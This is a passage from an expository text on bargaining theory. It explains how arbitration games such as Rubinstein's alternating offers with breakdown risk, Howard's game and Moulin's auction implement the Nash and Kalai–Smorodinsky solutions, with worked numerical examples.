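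*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* examines back-and-forth offers on more than 25 million eBay listings. One third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as theorists predict for players who know everything about each other. Most ended in delay or disagreement, which theorists usually explain by the players' ignorance. People therefore do trade offers as in the models, but they often lack the shared knowledge the models depend on.

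Guarantees are harder to find outside theory, because negotiators rarely have a lottery to fall back on if they reject an offer. Some business contracts provide something close to this through a clause called a Texas shootout. One owner names a price, and the other must either buy the first owner's share or sell their own at that price. The second owner therefore has a binding alternative, and the first owner sets its value. The second owner has more reason to buy if the price is low and to sell if it is high. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2010) reports that such clauses are common but owners rarely use them. In the paper's model, owners who know different things about the firm's value prefer to make ordinary offers. Courts can enforce the clauses, as a Texas court did in January 2026 (National Law Review, *Texas Business Court Grants Summary Judgment and Enforces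 “Texas Shootout” Buy-Sell Clause*, 2026).

Some arbitration procedures use neither offers nor guarantees. Anbarci (2006), in *Finite Alternating-Move Arbitration Schemes and the Equal Area Solution*, analyses one in which parties select an arbitrator by taking turns crossing names off a list. In another common method, both sides strike and rank names at the same time. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, find problems with this method in theory and in experiments, and get better results from a sequential procedure based on a shortlist. In *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025), players share a risk by posting price schedules in turn, and the last one to move picks the allocation.

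Anbarci shows that when players cross off options spread evenly over all reachable utility pairs, the outcome approaches the Equal Area solution as the number of options grows. This is the efficient outcome where a straight line from the disagreement point divides the set of reachable utility pairs into two equal areas. In the running example it gives player 1 a share of about 0.355, between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shares. But an arbitrator would have to know the players' utilities to spread the options this way. If the list instead contained the shares 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, player 1 would strike the small ones and player 2 the large ones until 0.5 was left. Player 1's attitude to risk would make no difference, because neither player ever has to compare a share with a gamble.

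### Games with random outcomes

*Random Extensive Form Games and its Application to Bargaining*, first circulated in 2015, is the strongest challenge to offers and approvals. In it, Arieli and Babichenko ask whether a game with hardly any design could implement a standard solution, meaning one that is efficient, treats the players symmetrically and does not depend on the scale of utility.

The game is a tree in which every move is a choice between two branches, so after n moves play reaches one of 2ⁿ end points. The arbitrator assigns each end point a utility pair drawn uniformly and independently at random from the set of all reachable pairs. The players see the whole tree before choosing branches, and no move is a proposal, an acceptance or a rejection.

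If the players alternate, the equilibrium outcome of a deep tree is almost certain to lie close to one particular efficient point. The calculation is easiest for two risk-neutral players dividing a fixed amount. Let F be the probability that a part of the tree yields player 1 at most x. When player 1 chooses between two such parts, the probability that both yield at most x is F². One move earlier, player 2 chooses the lower of two such results, so the probability becomes 2F² − F⁴. Repeating this step pushes F towards 0 if it starts below 0.618 and towards 1 if it starts above. Since F starts at x, nearly every deep tree gives player 1 about 0.618 of the amount. Player 1 gets the larger share because player 1 moves last.

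Tossing a coin at each node to decide who moves would remove this advantage, but the two players' choices would then cancel out, F would never change, and every division would remain as likely as it was at the start. Arieli and Babichenko therefore combine the two methods. Player 1 controls each node on every other level with probability 1/2 + ε, and player 2 controls each node on the levels in between with the same probability. For any fixed ε above zero, the outcome settles near one efficient point as the tree gets deeper. If the set of reachable pairs is symmetric, this point approaches equal utilities as ε shrinks. In the example of a fixed amount, ε = 0.1 gives player 1 about 0.525. The limit as ε goes to zero defines a new standard solution.

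The theorem covers almost all games of this kind, but it holds only for two players and yields the solution approximately. The model has no disagreement outcome. The trees can also be enormous. With ε = 0.1, F moves away from its balance point by only about 2 per cent for every two levels, so it takes more than two hundred levels to bring most outcomes within 0.05 of the limit. A tree with two hundred levels has about 10⁶⁰ end points, and the players would have to reason backwards from all of them.

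The outcome also depends on the number of branches. With three branches at each node and a small ε, the game no longer settles near one point, but ends at one player's favourite outcome or the other's with nearly equal probability.

The abstract of the 2016 journal version, *Random extensive form games* (Arieli and Babichenko), presents the method as a way to implement an efficient outcome and does not mention bargaining solutions. *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) gives another way to get efficiency alone. It shows that a mediator who does not know the payoffs can get an efficient outcome in any two-player game by having the players make voluntary commitments in a certain order. With four or more players, no order guarantees an efficient outcome in every game.

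The main difficulty for the partners' arbitrator is drawing the outcomes, because drawing uniformly from the reachable utility pairs requires knowing the partners' utilities. The arbitrator could draw divisions of the money instead, but then the partners would only ever choose between riskless shares. With a small ε and a deep enough tree, player 1 would get about half regardless of attitude to risk, whereas the Nash share depends on it.

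## Alternating offers with a risk of breakdown

The partners can take turns proposing divisions of the money. Player 1 makes an offer, and player 2 accepts or refuses it. After a refusal, player 2 makes an offer and player 1 answers, and so on. To penalize refusals, the arbitrator adds only a random draw after each one, which ends the talks in disagreement with probability ε, the breakdown risk. The arbitrator can run this game without knowing anybody's preferences, and when ε is small the partners settle close to the Nash solution.

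### Why the talks need an open end

Lecture slides by Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, build up the game one round at a time. With a single round, player 1 takes everything, as in the ultimatum game. With two rounds and no penalty for refusing, player 2 rejects any opening offer short of the whole unit, because player 2 makes the last offer and can take everything then. With a penalty of ε = 0.1, refusing gives player 2 a 0.9 chance of the whole unit, so player 1 offers 0.9 and keeps 0.1.

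With three rounds, player 1 makes the last offer and has the advantage again. Player 1 would take everything in round three, so in round two player 2 must offer player 1 a utility of 0.9, which requires a share of 0.81. That leaves player 2 with 0.19, which is worth 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171 to player 2 in round one. Player 1 therefore offers 0.171 and keeps 0.829.

| Rounds allowed | Player 1's share, ε = 0.1 | Player 1's share, ε = 0.01 |
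|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.353 | 0.088 |
| 21 | 0.396 | 0.827 |
| No limit | 0.369 | 0.337 |

A deadline favours the player who makes the last offer, and when ε is small this advantage fades slowly as the number of rounds grows. With ε = 0.01, moving from 20 rounds to 21 still raises player 1's share from 0.088 to 0.827. An arbitrator who wants a small ε therefore has to leave the bargaining open-ended or set a very distant deadline.

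Ariel Rubinstein solved the open-ended game in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). In that model a refusal causes delay, and both players would rather have a given share sooner than later. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this model with a second one in which, as in the arbitrator's game, the players do not mind waiting but a refusal may end the talks.

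### Two equations

Whenever player 1 is about to make an offer in the open-ended game, the situation is the same as at the start, whatever the players have said before. So it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which each player always makes the same offer.

Let player 1's offer give the players utilities u1 and u2, and let player 2's offer give them v1 and v2. Both offers lie on the frontier, since a proposer has no reason to waste anything. As in the two-move game with a guarantee, each offer leaves the other player exactly indifferent between accepting and refusing:

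v1 = (1 − ε) · u1

u2 = (1 − ε) · v2

By the first equation, player 1 is indifferent between accepting player 2's offer and refusing it for a 1 − ε chance to make the offer worth u1. The second equation gives the same condition for player 2.

In the running example, u2 = 1 − u1² and v2 = 1 − v1². Write d for 1 − ε. Substituting into the second equation gives

1 − u1² = d · (1 − d² · u1²), so u1² = (1 − d)/(1 − d³) = 1/(1 + d + d²).

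Player 1's share is u1², so when player 1 moves first and ε = 0.1, the share is 1/(1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.369. When player 2 moves first, player 1's share is d² times as large, or about 0.299.

Player 1's offer leaves player 2 with a utility of 0.631. Refusing gives player 2 the same expected utility, because there is a 0.9 chance of reaching player 2's own offer, which leaves player 2 with 0.701, and 0.9 × 0.701 = 0.631. If player 1 asks for more, player 2 refuses, and player 1's expected utility falls from 0.607 to 0.492.

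Under the same rules, the division changes when player 1's preferences change. The table uses three utility functions for player 1. Any rules that implement the Nash solution must lead to a different division for each.

| Player 1's utility | Nash share | ε = 0.1, moving first | ε = 0.1, moving second | ε = 0.01, moving first | ε = 0.01, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
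| √x | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.330 |
| fourth root of x | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.160 | 0.204 | 0.196 |

### Why there is no other equilibrium

The two equations describe one equilibrium. An arbitrator also needs to know that there are no others, including complicated ones in which players change their offers in response to earlier insulting offers. Avner Shaked and John Sutton published a short proof in 1984, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) reproduce in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. The proof puts limits on the best and worst equilibrium payoffs without specifying the strategies.

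Take ε = 0.1 again, and let m be the smallest share that player 1 gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when moving first. If player 2 moves first, player 1 can refuse and expect a utility of at least 0.9 × √m, which is the utility of a share of 0.81m. Player 2 therefore gets at most 1 − 0.81m when moving first. If player 1 moves first, player 2 gets at most 0.9 × (1 − 0.81m) = 0.9 − 0.729m by refusing, and so accepts any offer above that. Player 1 can thus secure a share of 0.1 + 0.729m. Since m is player 1's smallest equilibrium share, m ≥ 0.1 + 0.729m, which gives m ≥ 0.369.

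Let M be the largest share that player 1 gets in any equilibrium when moving first. The same steps with the inequalities reversed show that player 2 always gets at least 0.9 − 0.729M, so M ≤ 0.1 + 0.729M, which gives M ≤ 0.369. Player 1's worst and best equilibrium shares are therefore equal, so only one division is possible. Player 2 accepts the opening offer, because a refusal would leave player 1 with an outcome worth less than a share of 0.369, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

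Starting from the guess that player 1 gets nothing, applying the first bound repeatedly gives 0.1, 0.173 and 0.226, the shares in the games with two, four and six rounds. Starting from the guess that player 1 gets everything gives 0.829 and 0.704, the shares with three and five rounds. Binmore and colleagues report a general version of this connection in their 1989 survey. They state that if the open-ended game has a unique equilibrium outcome, it is the limit of the outcomes of games with a deadline as the deadline moves further away.

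Rasmusen (2001) explains that Rubinstein's own proof is harder because it covers a wide range of bargaining costs, while most applications use one of two special cases. Suzuki (1990), in *A Negotiation Process Implementing the Nash Bargaining Model Part II*, found that one step of the proof assumed that a certain set of solutions has no gaps, and showed how to reach the same conclusion without this assumption.

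The uniqueness result depends on two conditions. The pair of equations must have a single solution, which is always so if both players are risk-averse or risk-neutral. The players must also be able to divide the good finely. Suppose that two risk-neutral players share 100 coins and that ε is below 0.01. Then any division, such as 70 coins to 30, is an equilibrium outcome. If both players expect this division always to be proposed and player 1 asks for 71 instead, player 2 can accept 29 coins or refuse and have a better than 99 per cent chance of 30. Refusing is worth more than 29.7 coins, so player 2 refuses. Binmore and colleagues think that real bargainers usually perceive differences in money more finely than differences in the cost of delay, which would make the problem unimportant. An arbitrator can also check whether the smallest unit is small enough relative to ε. One cent is a ten-millionth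 of a $100,000 account, so the problem does not arise there when ε is 0.01.

### Why the limit maximizes the product

Multiply player 1's utility from the first offer by player 2's. Since u2 = (1 − ε) · v2 and (1 − ε) · u1 = v1,

u1 · u2 = u1 · (1 − ε) · v2 = v1 · v2.

The two players' offers always have the same Nash product. In the example with ε = 0.1, both products are about 0.383, compared with 0.385 at the Nash solution. Along a frontier that bulges outwards, the product rises to a single peak at the Nash solution and then falls, so two different offers with equal products must lie on opposite sides of it. The offers differ by ε · u1 in player 1's utility. This gap closes as ε shrinks, so both offers converge on the Nash solution.

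The argument works because a refusal reduces what each player stands to gain by the same fraction, and a fraction, like the Nash solution, does not depend on the units of utility.

For any fixed ε above zero, though, the outcome differs from the Nash solution because the player who moves first has an advantage. In the example, moving first is worth about 0.070 of the unit at ε = 0.1 and 0.0067 at ε = 0.01. The arbitrator cannot calculate the error and correct for it, because its size depends on the players' preferences, but can limit it in advance. Since the Nash solution lies between the two offers, the player who moves second always gets at least 1 − ε times their Nash utility, and the player who moves first gets at least their full Nash utility.

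Tossing a coin for the first move makes the game fairer and brings the expected result very close to the Nash solution. With ε = 0.1, the players' expected utilities before the toss are 0.5771 and 0.6661, compared with 0.5774 and 0.6667 under the Nash solution. The result falls slightly short of the frontier because the toss adds a small risk that both players would prefer to avoid.

The arbitrator cannot remove the error by setting ε to zero. Refusing an offer would then carry no risk, and each player could hold out for any division they both expected, so every division would be an equilibrium outcome. If ε is positive but so small that refusing reduces a player's expected gain by only a hundredth, slight annoyance is enough to make the player refuse an offer that, in theory, they should accept. People in laboratory games often refuse such offers.

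### Why an arbitrator should not use delay

Many negotiations don't end at random, and the parties settle because delay makes an agreement worth less to them. An arbitrator could reproduce this by making the partners wait a week after each refusal. Rubinstein's game then applies, with each player's discount factor (the value today of getting one unit a round later) in place of 1 − ε.

The arbitrator controls ε but not the players' discount factors. If each player's utility is their share multiplied by their discount factor for each round of waiting, player 1's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2) as the rounds get shorter, where r1 and r2 are the players' discount rates. Suppose player 1 is under pressure from creditors and has a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, while player 2's is 5 per cent. Player 1 then gets 5/25, or a fifth. Paying off the debts would raise player 1's share, even if player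 1's attitude to risk stayed the same.

In the game with delay, the division does not depend on the players' attitudes to risk. Suppose a risk-neutral player 1 values a share x received after t rounds at x · 0.9^t. The square root of this expression, √x · 0.949^t, describes a cautious player 1. Both formulas rank every dated share in the same way, since taking a square root preserves order. They rank gambles differently, but the players never face a gamble in this game. A cautious player 1 would therefore get the same share as a risk-neutral one who feels the same about waiting, although their Nash shares differ.

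Binmore and colleagues make this point in the summary of their 1986 article, where they say that both models lead to the Nash solution, but "with utilities that reflect the incentive to settle". When that incentive is a risk of breakdown, the utilities describe choices between gambles. These are the utilities Nash had in mind and the ones the partners' arbitrator cares about. In the model with delay, the utilities describe choices between sooner and later outcomes.

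Charging a fee for each round works even worse. If each player's utility is their share minus a fixed cost per round, the player with the lower cost gets everything when moving first, and all but an amount equal to their own cost when moving second. If the arbitrator charges both players the same moderate fee, the game has many equilibria. In some of them, the players reject offers before they agree, so they lose part of the money to fees.

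Real talks take time, so some impatience will also affect the outcome of a game with breakdown risk. According to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, when rounds are short and breakdown leaves both players with nothing, the outcome maximizes the product of the players' utilities, each raised to the power 1/(λ + r), where λ is the rate of breakdown per unit of time and r is that player's discount rate. If the discount rates are equal, so are the powers, and the outcome is the Nash solution. Suppose the partners meet once a month, ε is 0.01, and their discount rates are 24 and 3 per cent a year. The breakdown rate is then about 12 per cent a year, and player 1's share falls from a third to about 0.17. If they instead exchange an offer every ten minutes, the breakdown rate is thousands of times higher than either discount rate and impatience has no noticeable effect, so the arbitrator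 should hold the whole negotiation in one sitting.

### Breaking down and walking out

The second condition in the 1986 summary is that one must choose the proper disagreement point. In the arbitrator's game, this is whatever the players get when the random draw ends the talks. A player's right to leave is separate from the disagreement point and has a very different effect.

Suppose that a breakdown would give player 2 half the unit and player 1 nothing. Player 2 now has less to lose from refusing an offer, and the limit maximizes √x · (1 − x − 1/2), which gives player 1 a share of 1/6. Suppose instead that a breakdown leaves both with nothing, but player 2 may walk out after refusing an offer and take half the unit. In the limit, this right doesn't change the outcome, because player 2 can already expect two thirds by staying. The right matters only if it is worth more than player 2's Nash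 utility. If player 2 could get 0.8 by walking out, player 1 would have to offer 0.8 and keep 0.2.

The kind of guarantee described earlier is also such a right. A guarantee of 0.5 gives player 2 exactly 0.5 in the two-move game of a proposal and a guarantee, but player 2 never uses it in the open-ended game.

When a player can leave also matters. Shaked showed that there are several equilibria if a player can leave after the other rejects their offer, rather than after rejecting an offer themselves. The proposer can then present an offer as final, and the other player believes this in some equilibria but not in others. An arbitrator who lets the partners leave should therefore allow it only to a player who has just rejected an offer.

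### Getting the Nash solution exactly

Duman and Trockel (2016), in *On non-cooperative foundation and implementation of the Nash solution*, modify Rubinstein's game so that its equilibrium payoffs are exactly those of the Nash solution. They first use weakly subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is less demanding than subgame perfection. In the working-paper version, they change the game again and get the exact result with ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium. They also give a general rule for turning approximate results of this type into exact ones.

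Duman and Trockel do not think this solves the arbitrator's problem. They conclude that neither the approximate result, which economists have often read as an implementation of the Nash solution, nor their own exact results justify that reading, except in very rare cases where the range of possible preferences is extremely restricted. A theorist can support a solution with a game built for one bargaining problem with known utilities, but an arbitrator's rules cannot depend on the utilities.

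By that standard, the breakdown game in which the partners offer each other sums of money does better than a game written in terms of utilities. Its rules refer only to divisions and ε, and they work for every pair of risk-averse or risk-neutral partners. But when ε is above zero, the game does not fully implement the Nash solution. An arbitrator who accepts a stated margin of error can use it, but getting the exact division requires another design, such as Howard's.

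### Who proposes when

Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, allows any fixed order of proposers, not only strict alternation, with or without a final round. The players are risk-neutral and discount the future at constant rates. For two risk-neutral players, a breakdown risk of ε has the same effect as a common discount factor of 1 − ε, so Mao's results apply here too.

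Every such order of proposers has a single equilibrium outcome, in which the players agree at once. If both players have the same discount factor, we can find their shares by imagining a pie that shrinks with each refusal. Each player gets the total amount the pie would lose through refusals of that player's offers. Suppose that there are six rounds, player 1 proposes in rounds one, two and six, player 2 proposes in rounds three to five, and ε = 0.1. The pie would shrink from 1 to 0.81 over the first two rounds, and the remaining 0.59 would disappear after the last refusal, so player 1 gets 0.19 + 0.59 = 0.78. An additional turn to propose always helps the player who gets it.

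An arbitrator can therefore steer the outcome just by choosing the order of turns. Mao proves that every division can be reached by some order if the two discount factors add up to at least 1, which means a breakdown risk ε of at most one half. If they add up to less than 1, almost no division can be reached this way.

To see why, suppose that the game from round two onwards would give player 1 a share y. If player 2 proposes in round one, player 1 gets d · y, which lies between 0 and d. If player 1 proposes, she gets 1 − d · (1 − y), which lies between 1 − d and 1. These two ranges cover everything from 0 to 1 when d is at least a half, but when d is 0.4 they leave out everything between 0.4 and 0.6. Each later round leaves similar, smaller gaps inside each range, until hardly anything is left.

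An arbitrator who wants the Nash solution should use this flexibility carefully. If player 1 makes two offers for every one by player 2, then as ε shrinks the outcome maximizes u1² · u2 instead of u1 · u2, and player 1's share in the running example rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the players instead take turns making two offers each, the outcome still converges to the Nash solution, because only the proportion of offers each player makes matters in the limit.

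Unequal breakdown risks have the same effect as unequal turns. Liu and Erkip (2010), in *Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games over the Gaussian Interference Channel*, apply the breakdown game to two users of a radio channel whose signals interfere with each other. The users bargain over their transmission rates, and after a refusal, the user who made the offer may turn to a third user. Liu and Erkip let the probability of breakdown depend on who refused, and they report that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as both probabilities approach 0. This is correct only if the ratio of the probabilities also approaches 1. If a refusal by player 2 ends the talks twice as often as a refusal by player 1, player 1's share in the running example again tends to 1/2 as both probabilities approach 0.

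## Exact games for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The breakdown game only approximates the Nash solution, because any ε above zero gives the first mover a small advantage. The advantage disappears if the players choose the risk themselves, and the game then needs only a few moves. Howard (1992), in *A social choice rule and its implementation in perfect equilibrium*, used this principle to design a game that implements the Nash solution exactly. Moulin (1984), in *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, had already used an auction to implement the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution exactly.

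An arbitrator can run both games without knowing the players' utilities, since the rules use only outcomes and probabilities. Haake and Trockel (2007), in *On Maskin monotonicity of solution based social choice rules*, note that Howard and Moulin define a solution as a function of the players' preferences over outcomes rather than of the available utility pairs.

### Howard's game

A short version for two players has four steps.

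1. Player 1 names an outcome y.
2. Player 2 names an outcome x and a probability p.
3. The arbitrator makes a random draw. With probability 1 − p, the game ends in disagreement.
4. If the game continues, player 1 chooses between x and a lottery that gives y with probability p and disagreement otherwise.

One can read the moves as an argument in which player 2 objects to y, asks for x instead, and backs the objection by taking a risk that the talks fail. Player 1 can still insist on y, but only by running the same risk again.

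At the last step, player 1 takes x if u1(x) is at least p · u1(y). Player 2 would like p to be high, because the game survives the draw with probability p. But a high p also makes it more attractive for player 1 to insist on y, so player 2 then has to make x more generous. The best x leaves player 1 exactly indifferent, which means that u1(x) = p · u1(y), or p = u1(x)/u1(y). Player 2's expected utility is then

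p · u2(x) = u1(x) · u2(x) / u1(y).

Player 1 has already fixed u1(y), so player 2 can change only the numerator, which is the Nash product (the product of the two utilities). Player 2 therefore maximizes the Nash product out of self-interest.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this formula applies only when x is worth no more to player 1 than y. If y gives player 1 at least the Nash utility, player 2 can name the Nash outcome as x. If y gives player 1 less, player 2 has no reason to object and names x = y with p = 1.

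Suppose player 1 opens greedily in the running example and asks for a share of 0.81, which is worth 0.9 and would leave player 2 with 0.19. Player 2 can reply with any p, and the table gives the best x for four values of p.

| p | Utility player 1 must get from x | Player 2's utility from x | Player 2's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.482 | 0.385 |
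| 0.64 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.428 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.798 | 0.399 |

Player 2 does best with p of about 0.64 and the Nash outcome. If the game continues after the draw, player 1 accepts a third of the unit, because a 0.64 chance of utility 0.9 is worth no more than the 0.577 that a third gives. Before the draw, there is a 36 per cent chance that both players get nothing, so player 1's expected utility is only 0.64 × 0.577, or about 0.37.

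Other openings work out as follows.

| Share player 1 asks for | Share player 2 offers in reply | p | Player 1's expected utility | Player 2's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.900 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.816 | 0.471 | 0.544 |
| 0.81 | 1/3 | 0.642 | 0.370 | 0.428 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 0.333 | 0.385 |

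Player 1 gets whatever they ask for up to a third. Above a third, each increase in the demand lowers p enough to more than cancel the gain. Player 1 therefore opens with the Nash outcome, and player 2 agrees by naming the same outcome with p = 1, so the draw carries no risk. The result would be the same if player 2 opened, so neither player gains from moving first.

The calculation did not use the particular form of the utility functions. Under the same rules, a player 1 with utility x asks for a half, and one with utility equal to the fourth root of x asks for a fifth. These are the Nash shares, which the arbitrator wanted to implement without knowing player 1's utility function.

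### An example with three outcomes

Howard used a small example, which Haake and Trockel retell, to show that the Nash solution is not Maskin monotonic. Two players can agree on S or V, or disagree and both get a utility of 0. S gives each player a utility of 1. V gives player 2 a utility of 2, and gives player 1 either 0 or 3/4, depending on player 1's preferences. If V gives player 1 0, the Nash solution is S, because the product of utilities is 1 for S and 0 for V. If V gives player 1 3/4, its product is 1.5 and the Nash solution is V. In both cases player 1 likes S best and player 2 ranks it between V and disagreement, so a Maskin monotonic solution that chose S in the first case would also choose it in the second.

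Howard's game separates the two cases. Suppose player 1 opens with S and V is worth 3/4 to player 1. Player 2 replies with V and p = 3/4. Player 1 is then willing to take V, so player 2 expects 1.5 rather than the 1 from S, while player 1 expects only 3/4 × 3/4, or about 0.56. Player 1 does better by opening with V, which gives 0.75.

Now suppose that V is worthless to player 1. Player 1 would accept V only if p were 0, so player 2 gains nothing by asking for it. Player 2 also gains nothing by asking for a lottery that gives V with probability q and S otherwise. The lottery is worth 1 − q to player 1 and 1 + q to player 2, and the product, 1 − q², is below 1, so S stands.

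In this example, player 1's favourite outcome gives player 2 a utility of 1, which violates the usual assumption that one player's favourite leaves the other with nothing. The game still works because its threats do not rely on favourites. Player 1's fallback is a chance of the outcome player 1 proposed. Goel and Krishnaswamy report that doing without this assumption forced Howard to look for a more complicated design than Moulin's. With two players the added complexity is small, and doing without the assumption makes the game suitable for partners choosing a shared office or a buyer for their firm.

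### Moulin's auction

Serrano gives the rules of Moulin's game for two players.

1. Both players bid a number between 0 and 1 at the same time.
2. The higher bidder proposes an outcome. If the bids are equal, a rule fixed in advance decides who proposes, and here it picks player 1.
3. The other player accepts or rejects the proposal.
4. After a rejection, the player who rejected makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer with probability equal to the winning bid. Otherwise, the game ends in disagreement.

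A player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can ask for everything, as in the ultimatum game, so rejecting a proposal is worth exactly the winning bid. *Two support results for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in small object division markets* (Haake, 2005) describes the mechanism as one in which players bid for "fractions of dictatorship". The winner gets to propose and in return guarantees the other player a payoff equal to the bid.

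After the bidding, the players play the two-move game of a proposal and a guarantee, so the proposer leaves the other player exactly the winning bid. The table shows what each player would get in each role.

| Winning bid | Player 1 proposes: u1 | Player 1 responds: u1 | Player 2 proposes: u2 | Player 2 responds: u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.775 | 0.400 | 0.840 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
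| 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.7 | 0.548 | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0.700 |
| 0.8 | 0.447 | 0.800 | 0.360 | 0.800 |

Both players would rather propose when the winning bid is low and respond when it is high. If both bid 0.5 and player 1 wins the tie, player 2 gets 0.5. Player 2 would do better to bid 0.51, propose, and keep 0.74. If both bid 0.7 and player 1 wins the tie, player 1 keeps only 0.548. Player 1 would do better to bid less and let player 2 propose, because player 2 would then have to leave player 1 with 0.7. If the bids differ, the higher bidder could bid slightly less, still propose, and give away less. The only remaining possibility is that both bid 0.618, where proposing and responding are worth the same to both players. Player 1 then gets a share of 0.382, the Kalai–Smorodinsky division, whoever wins the tie.

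In this auction, unlike in most simultaneous bidding, players do not have to guess what the other will do. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, explain that the Kalai–Smorodinsky bid is a maxmin strategy, which gives a player the best possible worst case. A player who bids 0.618 and wins can offer the other player 0.618 and keep 0.618. If the bid loses, the player is guaranteed at least 0.618, because the winning bid must be at least as high. Each player can therefore secure 0.618, and no outcome gives one of them more than that without giving the other less, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives both players exactly 0.618, even if they choose their bids at random.

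The bids vary with the players' preferences, as the arbitrator needs. If both players are risk-neutral, both bid 0.5 and player 1 gets half the unit. If player 2 is risk-neutral but player 1's utility is the fourth root of x, both bid about 0.724 and player 1 gets about 0.276. The bids are higher when player 1 values a small share more, because player 2 can then provide a given guarantee to player 1 with less of the good.

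### Naming a fraction and choosing sides

Haake gives another exact game for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which the players move one at a time. Two people divide several objects, and each values a bundle by adding up the values of its parts. Player 1 names a fraction, and player 2 then either buys a bundle or passes. If player 2 buys, the prices equal player 1's valuations, and the budget leaves player 1 exactly that fraction of the value player 1 places on all the objects. If player 2 passes, player 1 buys a bundle at prices equal to player 2's valuations and must leave player 2 the same fraction of the value player 2 places on all the objects.

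Both options are efficient, so the one that is better for player 2 is worse for player 1. Player 1 therefore names the fraction that makes the two options equally good, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction. Haake calls the result a "support" of the solution. The drawback is that the prices are the players' own valuations, so an arbitrator would need to know those valuations to post the prices.

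Guarantees can replace the prices. Player 1 names a number p, and player 2 decides which of them will propose and which will hold a guarantee of p. If player 1 names 0.5 in the running example, player 2 chooses to propose, and player 1 gets 0.5. If player 1 names 0.7, player 2 takes the guarantee, and player 1 gets 0.548. Player 1 does best by naming 0.618. This is like one person cutting a cake and the other choosing a piece, except that player 1 has to make the two roles equally good instead of the two pieces.

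### What a refusal leads to

The games differ most in what a player can fall back on. Moulin's auction offers a chance of the whole unit, while Howard's game offers a chance of something that player 1 has already proposed.

Serrano relates this to Nash's remark that there is no "action at a distance" in bargaining. Nash meant that options far from the settlement should not affect it, and he used this to justify the condition about discarded options. In the alternating-offers game with a small ε, players propose only divisions close to the Nash solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does depend on distant options, namely each player's best outcome, and Moulin's auction uses these outcomes as threats.

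Suppose that one of the partners, player 1, needs 0.64 of the unit to pay off the debts and has almost no use for anything more. Player 1's utility is still √x up to 0.64 but barely rises after that, so the whole unit is now worth about 0.8 instead of 1 on the old scale. In Howard's game, player 1 still opens with a third, since neither the opening nor any sensible reply to it involves a share above 0.64. In Moulin's auction, a guarantee of p is now worth only 0.8p to player 1 on the old scale, so player 2 can offer less. The bids rise to about 0.693, and player 1's share falls from 0.382 to about 0.307. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions therefore differ on a question of fairness, which is whether player 1 should get less for having modest needs.

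Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn show that the fallback alone can account for the difference. In their game, both players first claim a utility. Each then bids a resistance, which is the probability of disagreement if the other player insists on their claim. A resistance is one minus a bid in Moulin's auction, so a resistance of 0.382 corresponds to a guarantee of 0.618. The player with the lower resistance makes a proposal, and the other player accepts it or insists. If proposers may offer any compromise, both players claim the maximum, the game becomes Moulin's auction, and the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If nobody may revise a claim, so that the proposer has to offer one of the two claims, the result is the Nash solution.

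To see why, suppose that player 1 claims half the unit, which gives the players utilities of 0.707 and 0.5, and player 2 claims three quarters, which gives them 0.5 and 0.75. Player 2 bids a resistance of 0.31 and proposes the three-quarters claim. Player 1 accepts 0.5, because insisting on half would give a 0.69 chance of 0.707, which is worth only 0.488. Player 1 cannot win in the same way, because player 2 would accept half only if insisting on three quarters carried a risk of at least a third, and a bid that high loses to 0.31. Player 2 prevails because the product of utilities is 0.375 under player 2's claim and 0.354 under player 1's. Each player can therefore gain by moving to a claim with a higher product, until both claim the Nash outcome.

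Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn also study rules that allow some revisions, and these can lead to outcomes between the two solutions.

### Mistakes and ties

In Howard's game, asking for too much at the start lowers both players' expected utilities. If player 1 asks for half the unit, the players' expected utilities fall by 0.106 and 0.122, because player 2's reply carries a real chance of disagreement. In Moulin's auction, a mistaken bid only redistributes utility. If player 1 bids 0.718 instead of 0.618, player 1's utility falls from 0.618 to 0.531 and player 2's rises to 0.718, but they still reach an efficient agreement. Bidding too low does not lower a player's utility as long as the other player bids 0.618.

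The auction is more fragile when player 2 decides whether to accept. Once both players have bid 0.618 and player 1 has made the predicted proposal, player 2 can expect 0.618 from either accepting or rejecting, but rejection leaves player 1 with nothing. In theory player 2 accepts, as in the two-move game. A cautious player 1 could break the tie by offering player 2 a utility of 0.63, which reduces player 1's own utility by only about 0.01.

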